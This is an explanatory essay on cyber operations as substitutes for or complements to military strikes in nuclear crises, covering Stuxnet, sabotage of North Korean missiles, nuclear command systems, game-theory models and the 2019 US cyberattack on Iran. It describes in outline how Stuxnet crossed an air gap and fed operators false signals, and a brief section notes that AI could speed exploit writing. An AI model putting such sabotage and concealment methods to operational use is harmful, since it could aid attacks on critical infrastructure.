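# AI-enabled cyber operations as an alternative to military strikes in a nuclear standoff

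## What a cyber option is and how crises escalate

A cyber option is a cyber operation that advisers offer a leader as a possible response to a crisis. Much of its appeal comes from nuclear standoffs, crises in which at least one side could use nuclear weapons. Suppose a leader has to answer an opponent's move by tomorrow. Diplomacy might work, but it can look like doing nothing. Sanctions take months to work. An air strike is kinetic, meaning it does damage by physical force, and it would probably kill people in a country that might respond with a nuclear weapon. A cyber operation is non-kinetic, meaning it uses no bombs or missiles, and it seems to fall between an air strike and the milder options. A cyber operation that lets the leader act without moving closer to war is an off-ramp.

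*The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) recounts the journalist David Sanger's reporting that George W. Bush complained in 2006 that he could either let Iran get the bomb or go to war to stop it, and told his advisers "I need a third option." US Strategic Command, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, came up with Olympic Games, a programme to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment with the malware now known as Stuxnet. By 2015 such options were part of Pentagon policy. That year's cyber strategy, quoted in the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), called for "viable cyber options" to control escalation.

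One attraction of cyber operations is their low risk of casualties. Smeets knew of no lethal offensive cyber operation when he wrote, and the operators sit far from any battlefield. A hidden operation also lets a government give way without losing face as it would under public sanctions, because it can pretend nothing happened. An attacker can also make some operations reversible. It can switch off a flood of junk traffic at will, or copy an opponent's data before wiping the originals and return the copies when the crisis ends. In its 2018 doctrine for cyberspace operations, the US Defense Department reasoned that effects its own forces can recall or end "may represent a lower risk of undesired consequences".

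It is hard to have all of this at once. If the operation is meant to change the opponent's mind, the opponent has to know who did it and notice it among other attacks. Britain's cyber security chief counted 188 "high-level" attacks on his country in three months around the start of 2017. Smeets also sees a conflict between force and reversibility. Wrecking a power plant does enough harm to matter, but the attacker cannot undo it. Damage that stays inside the computers is easier to reverse but may be too mild to influence the opponent.

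Fischerkeller (2022) argues in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* that reversibility is a defect in a crisis. He draws on the Cold War bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling's idea that the advantage goes to whoever leaves the opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A state that retaliates in a way it can easily undo keeps that last chance for itself, so the opponent may see weak commitment and push harder. Fischerkeller deduces this from bargaining theory, and no real crisis between nuclear powers is available to test it.

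### The stages of a cyber operation

A leader who must respond by tomorrow has a cyber option only if someone began preparing it long ago. The preparation generally proceeds as follows.

1. Operators find a flaw. A capability that uses a flaw to spy on a system, alter it or disable it is an exploit.
2. They gain access, a working way into the opponent's system. This need not involve faulty software at all. A password coaxed out of an employee will do, or an insider willing to help.
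3. They learn the target from inside: how it fits together, which machine controls what, how its defenders are likely to react.
4. They prepare an effect that suits this particular target, and test it.
5. Someone with the authority to do so gives the order, and the operators trigger the effect.
6. They check the result. This can be harder than after an air raid, because a disabled computer leaves no crater for a satellite to photograph.

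Offensive cyber operations take weeks, months or years to prepare, according to *Six Myths About Offensive Cyber Operations* (Ramsey and Colletti, 2020). Ramsey and Colletti, who both worked for US Cyber Command, the military organisation that runs American cyber operations, compare calling cyber attacks instantaneous to timing an airstrike from the release of the bomb. A 500-pound bomb will also work as well in ten years as it does now, against many kinds of target, whereas a new password or a software update can defeat a cyber operation that took years to build. As an example of how little this preparation can achieve, they cite the Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, which took many months to prepare and caused a six-hour outage for less than one percent of the population.

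Most of the preparation has to happen inside the opponent's network, and little of it transfers to another target. The Stuxnet code, for example, was built for Iran's centrifuges and could not have attacked North Korea's. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, conclude that starting preparation once a crisis has begun is "almost certainly too late". They make an exception for attacks that only flood a network with traffic, as Iranian hackers did to American banks in 2012, but those attacks did little harm. A leader with nothing prepared could therefore probably order some kind of attack within a day, but not one that could replace an air strike.

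Approval also takes time. McGhee (2016), in *Liberating Cyber Offense*, complained that clearing a target and checking for conflicts with other operations takes longer than for a conventional strike, even when standing orders already allow cyber operations. Ramsey and Colletti reply that the technical obstacles matter more than the legal and administrative ones. Both could be right, because approval may be the main delay when a state already has access to the target but matter little when it doesn't.

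In a crisis, a state's cyber options depend mostly on which of the opponent's networks it has already broken into, and the opponent may discover those intrusions. Governments search their networks harder once a crisis starts. When they find an intruder, they usually cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because the two look much the same from inside the network and one can turn into the other without visible sign.

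### Nuclear command and the routes to nuclear use

Such a discovery would be most alarming in a state's nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures used to warn of attack and to order or prevent nuclear launch. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) divides NC3 into warning sensors, command posts from which leaders can order a launch, delivery systems (bombers, missiles and submarines), and the communications that connect all of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American system is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the American system must let the president authorise nuclear use and stop anyone else from using the weapons, on purpose or by accident.

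Nuclear warning systems sometimes fail without any attacker. NORAD, the North American air defence command, has received false launch warnings because of faulty components, loose circuits and a nuclear war training tape that someone loaded into the live system by mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that it is at least technically possible to cause such errors deliberately. They add that an attacker would face formidable intelligence and planning problems, and that NORAD caught its own errors.

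Two terms from nuclear strategy explain why interference with nuclear command systems is so sensitive. Counterforce means attacks that aim to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. Deterrence depends on the ability to carry out a second strike. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that American deterrence depends on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances. A cyber operation that stopped launch orders from getting through would undo that guarantee without damaging any warheads.

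In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), the US defence research organisation RAND defined escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one or more participants consider significant. A leader can therefore escalate by crossing a line that only the opponent considers significant, without knowing where it lies. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), which examines how the layout of military networks affects nuclear risk, distinguishes three routes by which a conflict can reach nuclear use.

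Deliberate escalation is a chosen increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, made to gain advantage or avoid defeat. For much of the Cold War the United States planned to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces were about to overrun NATO's in Europe. Inadvertent escalation follows from actions that a state did intend, but whose effect on the opponent it did not foresee. One side might bomb a command post to protect its own aircraft, for instance, without realising that the other side's nuclear warnings pass through the same post, and the other side might conclude that a counterforce attack has begun. Accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader chose, as when a crew on high alert misunderstands an order and launches. (Fischerkeller and RAND also write of accidental escalation in a wider sense, where an operation has direct effects that nobody who ordered it intended. An attack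 on one small power network that blacks out a whole region would count.)

A cyber operation could contribute to any of these. A government that no longer trusts its ability to control its nuclear forces might decide to fire first. Schneider thinks it would take little to push North Korea to do so. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens pre-emptive use when a fatal attack on important strategic objects appears to be "on the horizon".

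*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) lists three ways that escalation can happen inadvertently. The target may mistake spying for an attack, malware may spread from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, or the target may blame its opponent for something a third party did. However, CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, notes that wars policymakers never authorised have historically been rare.

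The path to accidental use is less direct. Fear of hacking could lead a government to put its forces on alert and to predelegate, giving lower commanders advance authority to launch. These steps protect the second strike if the capital loses contact with its forces, but they also increase the number of people who can launch and reduce the time to catch a mistake.

### Substitutes, complements and the missing cases

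A cyber operation is a substitute when it replaces a strike and a complement when it accompanies one. Bush wanted Olympic Games as a substitute, partly to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Israel appears to have used a complement in September 2007, when its air force bombed a reactor in Syria. The aircraft had no stealth technology, but by Smeets's account the Syrian air defences displayed a false picture of the sky. Relying on a cyber operation in this way is risky because its failure could be disastrous for the pilots. Russia's 2008 attacks on Georgian networks, which coincided with its troops entering South Ossetia, were a looser complement. They made logistics and command harder for Georgia, but the Russian troops did not need them to advance.

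Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber operations usually complement military force rather than replace it, because a disabled network recovers and the attacker gains little unless it uses force before then. In a crisis, the target may be unable to tell for the first few hours whether a cyber operation is a substitute for force or a complement to it. A disabled radar could be the attacker's entire response or the start of an air raid.

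The evidence also doesn't come from a standoff between nuclear-armed states. Iran had no bomb in 2006, so the dispute was over a weapons programme and Iran could not answer with a nuclear weapon. As Gartzke and Lindsay point out, Stuxnet struck Iran's nuclear fuel cycle, not a nuclear command system. An enrichment programme takes years, which gives an attacker years to work on access, while a leader in a standoff may have days. Fischerkeller wrote in 2022 that there was no experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

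### The disagreement over escalation

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, distinguish "doubters", who doubt that cyber conflict will escalate into war, from "worriers", who fear it will. The record so far supports the doubters, since conflict inside cyberspace has grown steadily more intense but none of it has escalated into war outside cyberspace. Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argue that secrecy and deniability give leaders room to avoid escalating. Wilde (2022), in *Cyber as statecraft, not war*, argues that states turn to cyber operations as a workaround because deterrence is effective, but that physical weapons offer more speed and control once a conventional war has begun. Hu (2025), in *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, an opinion piece by a US Army lieutenant, goes furthest and predicts that cyber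 conflict will become the preferred, low-casualty outlet for rivalry between nuclear powers.

The worriers' strongest example is the nuclear command system, and some sceptics share their concern about it. Lonergan and Lonergan treat it as a narrow exception to their own argument. Gartzke and Lindsay, who are sceptical about cyberwar in general, call it the rare case in which "reality might be worse than the rhetoric". Their reason is that states deter nuclear attack by showing what they can do, while cyber operations depend on concealment. A state that has secretly disabled its opponent's launch system cannot reveal this without giving the opponent a chance to repair it. The opponent therefore keeps making threats that it may no longer be able to carry out, and each side has reason to expect the other to back down.

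The camps disagree mostly about how far the record of everyday rivalry applies to a crisis. Fischerkeller reviewed a leading dataset of cyber disputes between rival states and found that none included a crisis as international relations scholars define it, with vital interests at stake, little time and a heightened chance of war. Healey and Singh add that the record comes from decades in which the major cyber powers generally did not settle their differences by war. The record is therefore a weak guide for a leader in a nuclear standoff, though it is good evidence about ordinary hacking.

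### Two roles for AI

AI can help build a cyber operation by finding flaws, writing exploits, mapping the target and repairing access when the target changes. In 2020 Ramsey and Colletti thought it unlikely that human operators or intelligent malware could quickly map an unfamiliar system, find a weakness and produce an effect on command. They wrote before today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and before AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. If these shorten the preparation enough, a leader could acquire a new cyber option during a crisis. The opponent would know this and would have more reason to suspect every intrusion it found. AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws and spot attacks sooner, and Healey and Singh do not predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

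AI's other role is to advise decision-makers, which does not require access to an enemy network. It might sort warning data, compare responses or estimate how an opponent will react. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)*, a 2025 primer by the Institute for Security and Technology for a workshop on AI in these systems, covers strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Schneider sees a benefit in warning, because software that combines many sensors can keep a usable picture when some of them fail and can discard readings that do not fit. But she worries that operators who do not understand how the algorithm works may come to distrust everything it shows them after even a small manipulation. In a single crisis, a cyber operation that AI helped to build could therefore alter the data that an AI adviser relies on.

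## Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and North Korea's missiles

The best-documented cyber option is the one Bush chose for Iran. Much of what the public knows about its origins comes from Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which draws on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names. They told him that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Unit 8200, part of Israel's military, wrote the Stuxnet worm together. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) pairs his story with one from the Washington Post that also credits the two countries. Specialists who analyzed the code could not tell who had written it, so the attribution rests on what officials told reporters.

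### How Olympic Games worked

In 2006 Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz, an underground plant whose centrifuges spin uranium gas at supersonic speed to concentrate the form used in reactors and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. The Bush administration reviewed air strikes several times and concluded that they would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. The CIA had spent years slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's supplies, to little effect. Expectations for the cyber plan were also low, and one participant told Sanger that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears".

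The control computers at Natanz were air-gapped, meaning they had no cable or wireless link to the internet, so engineers and maintenance workers carried the code in, at first on thumb drives. Some were spies, and others didn't know they were carrying it. The first piece of code was a beacon, which took months to map how the plant's controllers ran the centrifuges and send the map back to the NSA. The two countries then wrote the worm itself and tested it on real centrifuges. Iran used the P-1, a Pakistani design, and the United States had some in storage that Libya had handed over when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Near the end of Bush's term, officials laid the rubble of a centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

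The first attacks on Natanz came in 2008. The worm recorded normal operations for weeks, then changed the centrifuges' speed so abruptly that they broke, while the control room received signals that all was well. No two attacks were exactly alike. The planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and for a time they did. When a few centrifuges failed, the operators shut down whole stands of 164 to look for sabotage, and managers fired people. According to talk at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the plant eventually posted staff beside the machines to radio back what they saw.

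The Americans worked so closely with Unit 8200 partly for its skill and its intelligence about Natanz, and partly to head off an Israeli air strike. Several officials told Sanger that the Israelis would hold off only if they believed the sabotage was working, and that they would believe it only if they took part in every stage. Obama, who inherited the programme in 2009 and approved each major step, told his aides it should continue because, if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy, and Israel might attack. These accounts are good evidence of what the Americans intended, although the officials had an interest in presenting the sabotage as a way to avoid war. They are weaker evidence about Israel's decision, because Sanger quotes no Israeli leader who says that the worm prevented a strike.

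In the summer of 2010 a new variant of the worm got onto an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges, and he later connected the computer to the internet. Because of a programming error, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant, and it copied itself around the world. One of the officials who briefed Obama suspected that an Israeli modification had caused the error, and Vice President Biden was sure of it, but Sanger could not establish who made the mistake. Obama asked whether to shut the programme down. His advisers said that nobody knew how much Iran had understood and that the worm was still doing damage, so he let it continue.

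### What the delay bought

According to Sanger, another version of the worm temporarily disabled just under 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, within weeks of the worm's exposure. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with only a limited number. The true figure is hard to determine even from the inspectors' cameras, which showed some wreckage but also Iranians removing machines that seemed to be working. A count of removed centrifuges would therefore include machines removed as a precaution as well as those damaged by American and Israeli sabotage.

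Internal estimates in the Obama administration put the setback at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical, because Iran's enrichment kept recovering, and by mid-2012 the country had enough material for five or more weapons if enriched further. Arithmetic supports some of their doubt, since a plant that loses a fifth of its centrifuges for a year loses about two and a half months of output. To reach 18 months, an estimate has to include the stands that operators shut down themselves, the time they spent looking for faults, and the expansion Iran would otherwise have carried out. Those losses may have been real, but estimating them requires guessing how fast Iran's program would have advanced without the worm.

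In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Natanz, and the American raid had cyber support. The earlier sabotage had at best helped to postpone air strikes. In the years between, sanctions tightened, and in 2015 Iran accepted an agreement that limited its enrichment. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium to higher levels than before. If Stuxnet kept Israel from attacking around 2010, it gave negotiators part of the time they needed. But Iran's enrichment had recovered well before the agreement, and Israel had other reasons to wait, including American opposition to a strike. Lindsay has since argued, in the summary of an event at the Hertie School in Berlin, that Stuxnet is better understood as part of two decades of discreet campaigns than as a single act of cyber warfare. That makes its separate contribution even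 harder to measure.

The US military also prepared for the possibility that delay and diplomacy would fail. Nitro Zeus, a plan that became public in 2016, called for cyberattacks on Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if war broke out. Unlike Olympic Games, which was meant to make bombing unnecessary, Nitro Zeus was meant to make it easier. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) describes it as a larger version of the trick Israel appears to have used against Syria's air defences, with hackers disrupting the defences on the morning of the main attack. The government set the plan aside after the 2015 agreement.

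### The subversive trilemma

The Olympic Games operation took two years to break its first centrifuges at Natanz. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zürich, argues that such operations are slow because of how hacking works. He compares hacking to the older practice of subversion, in which a spy gets inside an institution and turns it against its owners. Both depend on secretly exploiting someone else's system, and both usually fail if discovered.

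Maschmeyer measures cyber operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's hold over the opponent's system and the effects produced through it. Improving one tends to worsen the others. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. Larger effects require wider or deeper access, which gives defenders more chances to notice. To avoid surprises, the attacker has to study the system for longer or settle for less damage. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three.

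He tests this on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff undid the damage within 20 hours, and the election went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of GDP; spread far beyond Ukraine |
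| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Reached about 200 targets; no significant collateral damage |

NotPetya and BadRabbit make the clearest comparison because they shared most of their code. NotPetya spread by itself and got out of control. For BadRabbit, the same hackers replaced the automatic spreading with a fake software update that victims had to install by hand. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare and had a trivial effect. The two attacks on the power grid fit the pattern less well, since the one that took longer to prepare caused the shorter blackout. Long preparation seems to be necessary for a powerful and well-controlled operation, but it does not guarantee one.

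Stuxnet mostly fits Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Its designers wanted physical destruction in one plant and nowhere else, which required high intensity and high control and made the operation slow. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that development took five years. He also writes that operations of this type tend to be discovered prematurely, and an antivirus company in Belarus detected the worm on 17 June 2010. The designers lost control only partly, because the worm spread to computers all over the world but its destructive instructions were specific to the equipment at Natanz, so most copies did no physical damage. Nobody has publicly traced the error behind the leak to pressure for greater effect, although Obama had sped up the attacks and the new variants aimed at a critical part of the plant.

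Healey, who has twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, accepts the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control but doubts that they are unique to subversion. The commanders of American bombers over Germany in the Second World War faced them too. He would add secrecy to the list, and he reads Stuxnet as a case where the attackers gave up speed to stay hidden. He also objects to judging operations one at a time, because their effects may add up, and to judging them by years in which states chose to hold back. Maschmeyer had suggested that better detection would offset any help AI gave to attackers. Healey replies that probably only a small elite of defenders could afford such tools, which would leave attackers plenty of targets.

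Maschmeyer concludes that the cyber operations most likely to achieve something are so slow that they are "mostly useless in urgent crises". In his reply to Healey, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022), he adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Yet in the 2021 article he makes an exception for nuclear-armed rivals who expect to fight eventually, because conventional force is so dangerous for them that even an expensive and unreliable cyber operation may look worthwhile. A side that thinks it is losing may also accept poor control over the operation, which he warns could cause inadvertent escalation if the targets are military.

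### North Korea's missile tests

Some American officials were already asking in 2012 why the United States did not use such methods more aggressively against North Korea, according to Sanger. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that Obama had started, and Donald Trump had inherited, a covert programme against North Korea's missiles. *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (2017), a Good Authority article by Gartzke and Lindsay, describes it as a programme to "remotely manipulate data inside North Korea's missile systems". Military planners call the approach "left of launch" because it comes before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. It is appealing because missile defences such as the American THAAD system have to hit a missile that is already flying.

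The newspaper's report followed a run of failed tests. In 2016 North Korea tried eight times to launch the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that it calls the Hwasong-10, and only one flight succeeded. Americans who believed in the programme could cite this record, but it doesn't show why the launches failed. North Korea had not flight-tested the Musudan before 2016, and new missiles often fail. How suspicious seven failures look depends on the failure rate one expects from an untested design. If such a missile fails half the time, seven or more failures in eight attempts would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time. If it fails three times in four, they would happen more than a third of the time. Both figures assume that the launches were independent, but a single engine flaw could have ruined most of them.

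Outsiders also lack the evidence to settle the matter. They can track a launch, but the wreckage sinks or stays in North Korea, along with the engineers' data. If somebody sabotaged the missiles, they might have used faulty components, as the CIA had tried in Iran, and the explosion would look much the same from a distance. The American government has reason to keep a working method secret, and little reason to admit that one failed. The attackers at Natanz deliberately made sabotage look like bad engineering, and a successful operation against the Musudan would presumably have looked like that too, perhaps even to the North Koreans.

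American hackers may have delayed the Musudan, but they did not keep North Korea from getting long-range missiles. The country changed engines and successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range in July and November 2017.

Test failures are also weak evidence of what sabotage could achieve in a crisis. Making half of a rival's missiles fail would slow its testing but would not prevent a nuclear attack. Panda, in *Pentagon's goal of stopping enemy missiles before they're launched*, warns that American efforts of this kind leave Kim Jong-un guessing and could lead to trouble. A leader unsure that his missiles will work is tempted to fire first in a crisis and has a reason to build more of them.

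### The commitment problem

Gartzke and Lindsay see a deeper problem that would remain even if the exploit worked perfectly. A state can use a military capability to win a fight or to warn an opponent not to start one. Nuclear weapons are unusually good for warning because an opponent who knows about them still cannot reliably stop them. The otherwise secretive Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés.

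A cyber threat that describes the exploit in enough detail to be credible also tells the opponent what to repair, while a vague one sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, a name taken from bargaining theory. Stuxnet, by their account, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. In 1941 Japan could not warn the United States of what it was able to do at Pearl Harbor, because the Americans could not credibly promise to leave their fleet where it was. Likewise, a state that has broken into its rival's nuclear command system might prefer to reveal this and settle the dispute, but the rival cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw in place.

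So the attacker keeps quiet, which worries Gartzke and Lindsay more than the familiar fear that a state which finds an intruder will panic. They expect different results according to what the target knows:

- If the target never detects the break-in, both sides stand firm and war becomes more likely.
- If it detects the break-in but cannot repair the damage in time, it learns that it is weaker than it thought. It may then compromise, or it may fire before it loses more.
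- If it detects and repairs the damage, the balance returns to what it was, but the target now knows how hostile its opponent is, and the crisis can get worse.
- If it detects a break-in that never happened, it may give way to a bluff or make the same rash choices as if the threat were real.

Interest in attacking these systems predates modern hacking. An East German intelligence officer obtained papers, allegedly from a NATO source, about an American programme called Canopy Wing. The papers described blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay, who see most cyber operations as complements to force, doubt that the United States would have done this without also striking Soviet forces. In a nuclear standoff, such an exploit is therefore mostly useful as part of a counterforce strike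 and is a poor substitute for one.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a secret exploit can lead two careful governments into a war that neither would otherwise choose. State A and State B both claim a territory. If A yields, it gets 0. If A fights, it gains 40 but loses 100 to B's nuclear retaliation, unless its exploit blocks that retaliation. If the exploit works with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from fighting is 40 − 100 × (1 − *p*).

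| Chance that the exploit works | A's expected result from fighting |
|---|---|
| 0 (no exploit) | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| 0.5 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| 0.6 | 40 − 40 = 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 − 20 = +20 |

Without an exploit, A yields, because yielding is worth 0 and fighting is worth −60. Suppose A secretly acquires an exploit that it believes will work with probability 0.8. Fighting is now worth +20 to A, so A stands firm. B doesn't know about the exploit, so it still puts A's result from fighting at −60, expects A to yield, and stands firm too. A could try to correct B's mistake by revealing the exploit, but B would then repair the flaw, and fighting would again be worth −60 to A.

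A may be mistaken too. If the true probability is 0.5, A's actual expected payoff is −10 and it should have yielded. Such an error would be easy to make. The builders of Stuxnet could practise on Libyan centrifuges of the same model as Iran's, but no state has a working copy of its rival's nuclear command system, including its people and backup procedures. There is some evidence that A would err towards optimism, since *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) found that wargame players who held an exploit of this type were overconfident.

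The example assumes that A's leaders care only about the average outcome, that B retaliates for certain unless the exploit stops it, and that the exploit stops either every missile or none. The last assumption makes an attack look safer for A. If B has ten missiles and the exploit stops each one independently with probability 0.8, the chance that it stops all ten is only about 11 percent. However, A might also bomb the missiles or shoot some down.

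The most serious objection concerns the numbers. In the example A breaks even at a probability of 0.6, but only because retaliation costs just two and a half times what the stake is worth. If it costs 1,000 instead of 100, A needs a probability of 0.96, and an exploit that works with probability 0.8 leaves it at −160. Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reaches the same result more generally. He starts from the game of chicken, in which each side either stands firm or submits and both suffer most if neither submits. He then adds a chance that each side's nuclear attack fails because of the other's hacking. Standing firm becomes a state's best choice whatever its opponent does once that chance exceeds

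*p*\* = 1 / (1 + (*w* − *c*) / (*s* − *d*))

where *w* is what the state gets from winning, *c* from a compromise, *s* from submitting and *d* from a nuclear exchange. In a nuclear standoff the gap between submitting and a nuclear exchange should be far larger than the gap between winning and compromising, which puts the threshold close to 1. An exploit would have to be extremely reliable to change a sensible leader's decision.

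Soper also finds that hacking need not make nuclear war more likely. When neither side's capability reaches the threshold, the states stand firm more often, but more launches fail, which leaves the probability of a nuclear exchange unchanged. When only one side's capability exceeds the threshold, the other side submits. When both sides' capabilities exceed it, both stand firm, but so many launches fail that an exchange is less likely than in the original game when players choose their moves at random.

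These reassuring results hold when each side knows how good the other's hacking is, but the commitment problem is that neither side can know this. Soper also analyses a version with hidden capabilities. If each side thinks the other probably lacks a strong exploit, one possible outcome is that a state with a weak exploit stands firm against a state that secretly has a strong one, which is close to the situation of A and B.

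B might suspect that somebody has broken into its systems, since any nuclear state can read about Stuxnet and Canopy Wing. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that such suspicion might make states more careful, but they expect most to underestimate the danger. An exploit can also remain usable after it is revealed. Stuxnet did its greatest reported damage after its exposure, while Iran was still working out what it was, and an attacker might hide malware in hardware that the opponent cannot replace during a crisis. Such an attacker could briefly use the exploit as a threat, but any concession it won might not last once the opponent repaired its systems.

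A may also be unable to get such an exploit. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate their rivals' command systems, but he stresses the operational difficulties of gaining remote access. He and Gartzke expect the United States and Russia to be fairly hard targets for each other. They consider a pairing such as the United States and North Korea the most dangerous, because the stronger state has a better chance of getting in and fewer weapons to stop, while the weaker one may go to the brink believing its missiles will work.

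## The cyberattack on Iran after a cancelled air strike, June 2019

In June 2019 the United States carried out a cyber operation against Iran within hours of losing an aircraft, on the day President Trump cancelled an air strike. Newspapers were describing the operation within two days. Stuxnet, by contrast, took years and worked in secret. Whether Trump chose the 2019 operation instead of bombing, as is usually said, depends on when officials planned it and what it hit, and they have given conflicting accounts of the target.

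### The tankers, the drone and the cancelled strike

Tension had been rising since 2018, when Trump left the agreement limiting Iran's enrichment and began restoring sanctions. In May and June 2019 explosions damaged six tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the last two on 13 June. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

On 20 June Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its military, shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft worth around $220 million. The US government said the aircraft was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Trump approved strikes on targets such as radar and missile batteries, then called them off when planes were already in the air. He wrote the next day that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he called "not proportionate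 to shooting down an unmanned drone".

In NPR's *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike*, the correspondent Ron Elving thinks Trump probably heard the casualty estimate much earlier than he claimed, decided to proceed and then changed his mind. There is better evidence for Trump's claim that he cancelled the strike because of the expected deaths. Carden (2020), in *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, quotes the memoir of John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, in which Trump objects to "too many body bags". Bolton wanted the strike and nearly resigned over the cancellation, so he had little reason to invent a humane motive for it.

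That evening US Cyber Command attacked computers belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, with Trump's approval.

### Conflicting reports of the target

McLaughlin, Dorfman and Naylor (2019) broke the story for Yahoo News in *Pentagon Secretly Struck Back Against Iranian Cyberspies Targeting U.S. Ships*, reporting that the target was a spy group that had supported the mine attacks on the tankers and had spent years tracking ships through the Strait of Hormuz. A day later, Nakashima (2019) wrote in *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* that the attack had disabled computers used to control rocket and missile launches. Officials gave the Associated Press the same account, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019). Sources told Barnes and Gibbons-Neff of the New York Times about an attack on the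 intelligence group, and one person added that missile-launch computers had also been breached. The reporters noted that nobody could judge whether that breach had worked unless Iran tried to fire a missile and failed.

In late August officials gave reporters a different account of the target. *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakashima and Sonne, 2019) described it as a database that the Revolutionary Guard used to choose which tankers to attack. A senior defence official called the earlier reports about missiles inaccurate in a New York Times story that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also ran. Fox News reported another attack, in the days after the shoot-down, on the radar and intelligence installations that Iran had used against the drone.

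The spy group and the database are compatible as targets, because a group that helped plan attacks on tankers would need such a database. The accounts conflict over the missile computers. Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, takes the correction as a reminder that outsiders should be cautious about any report of this kind. The correction deserves some caution too, because by the New York Times's account, the officials spoke in August partly to answer doubts inside the administration about whether the operation had been worth the intelligence lost. A government that still had access to missile-control computers it had broken into would also have good reason to deny it. In June, officials may have wanted to make the response sound forceful just after the president had called off an air strike. The database is the better-supported target, but every version comes from anonymous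 sources.

Iran denied that any American cyberattack had succeeded, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Cyberattack Degraded Iran's Ability to Target Shipping*.

### Whether it replaced the strike

Planning for the cyber operation began before the crisis over the drone. Nakashima's sources said the operation had been in the works for weeks if not months, and that the Pentagon proposed launching it after the June attacks on the tankers. The Pentagon had therefore proposed it in response to a different provocation. This makes the phrase "instead of a strike" misleading, because it suggests that Trump compared two responses to the loss of the drone and chose the milder one.

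Barnes and Gibbons-Neff reported that the operation was a response to both the tankers and the drone, and that Washington let it go forward because it was meant to stay below the threshold of armed conflict. It therefore seems more likely that the operation was already planned when the air strike was cancelled than that it was ordered as a substitute. Bolton's memoir also suggests this, since it says Trump approved the strikes together with "other measures", which may have included the cyber operation. If so, Trump ordered both and then withdrew only the strikes.

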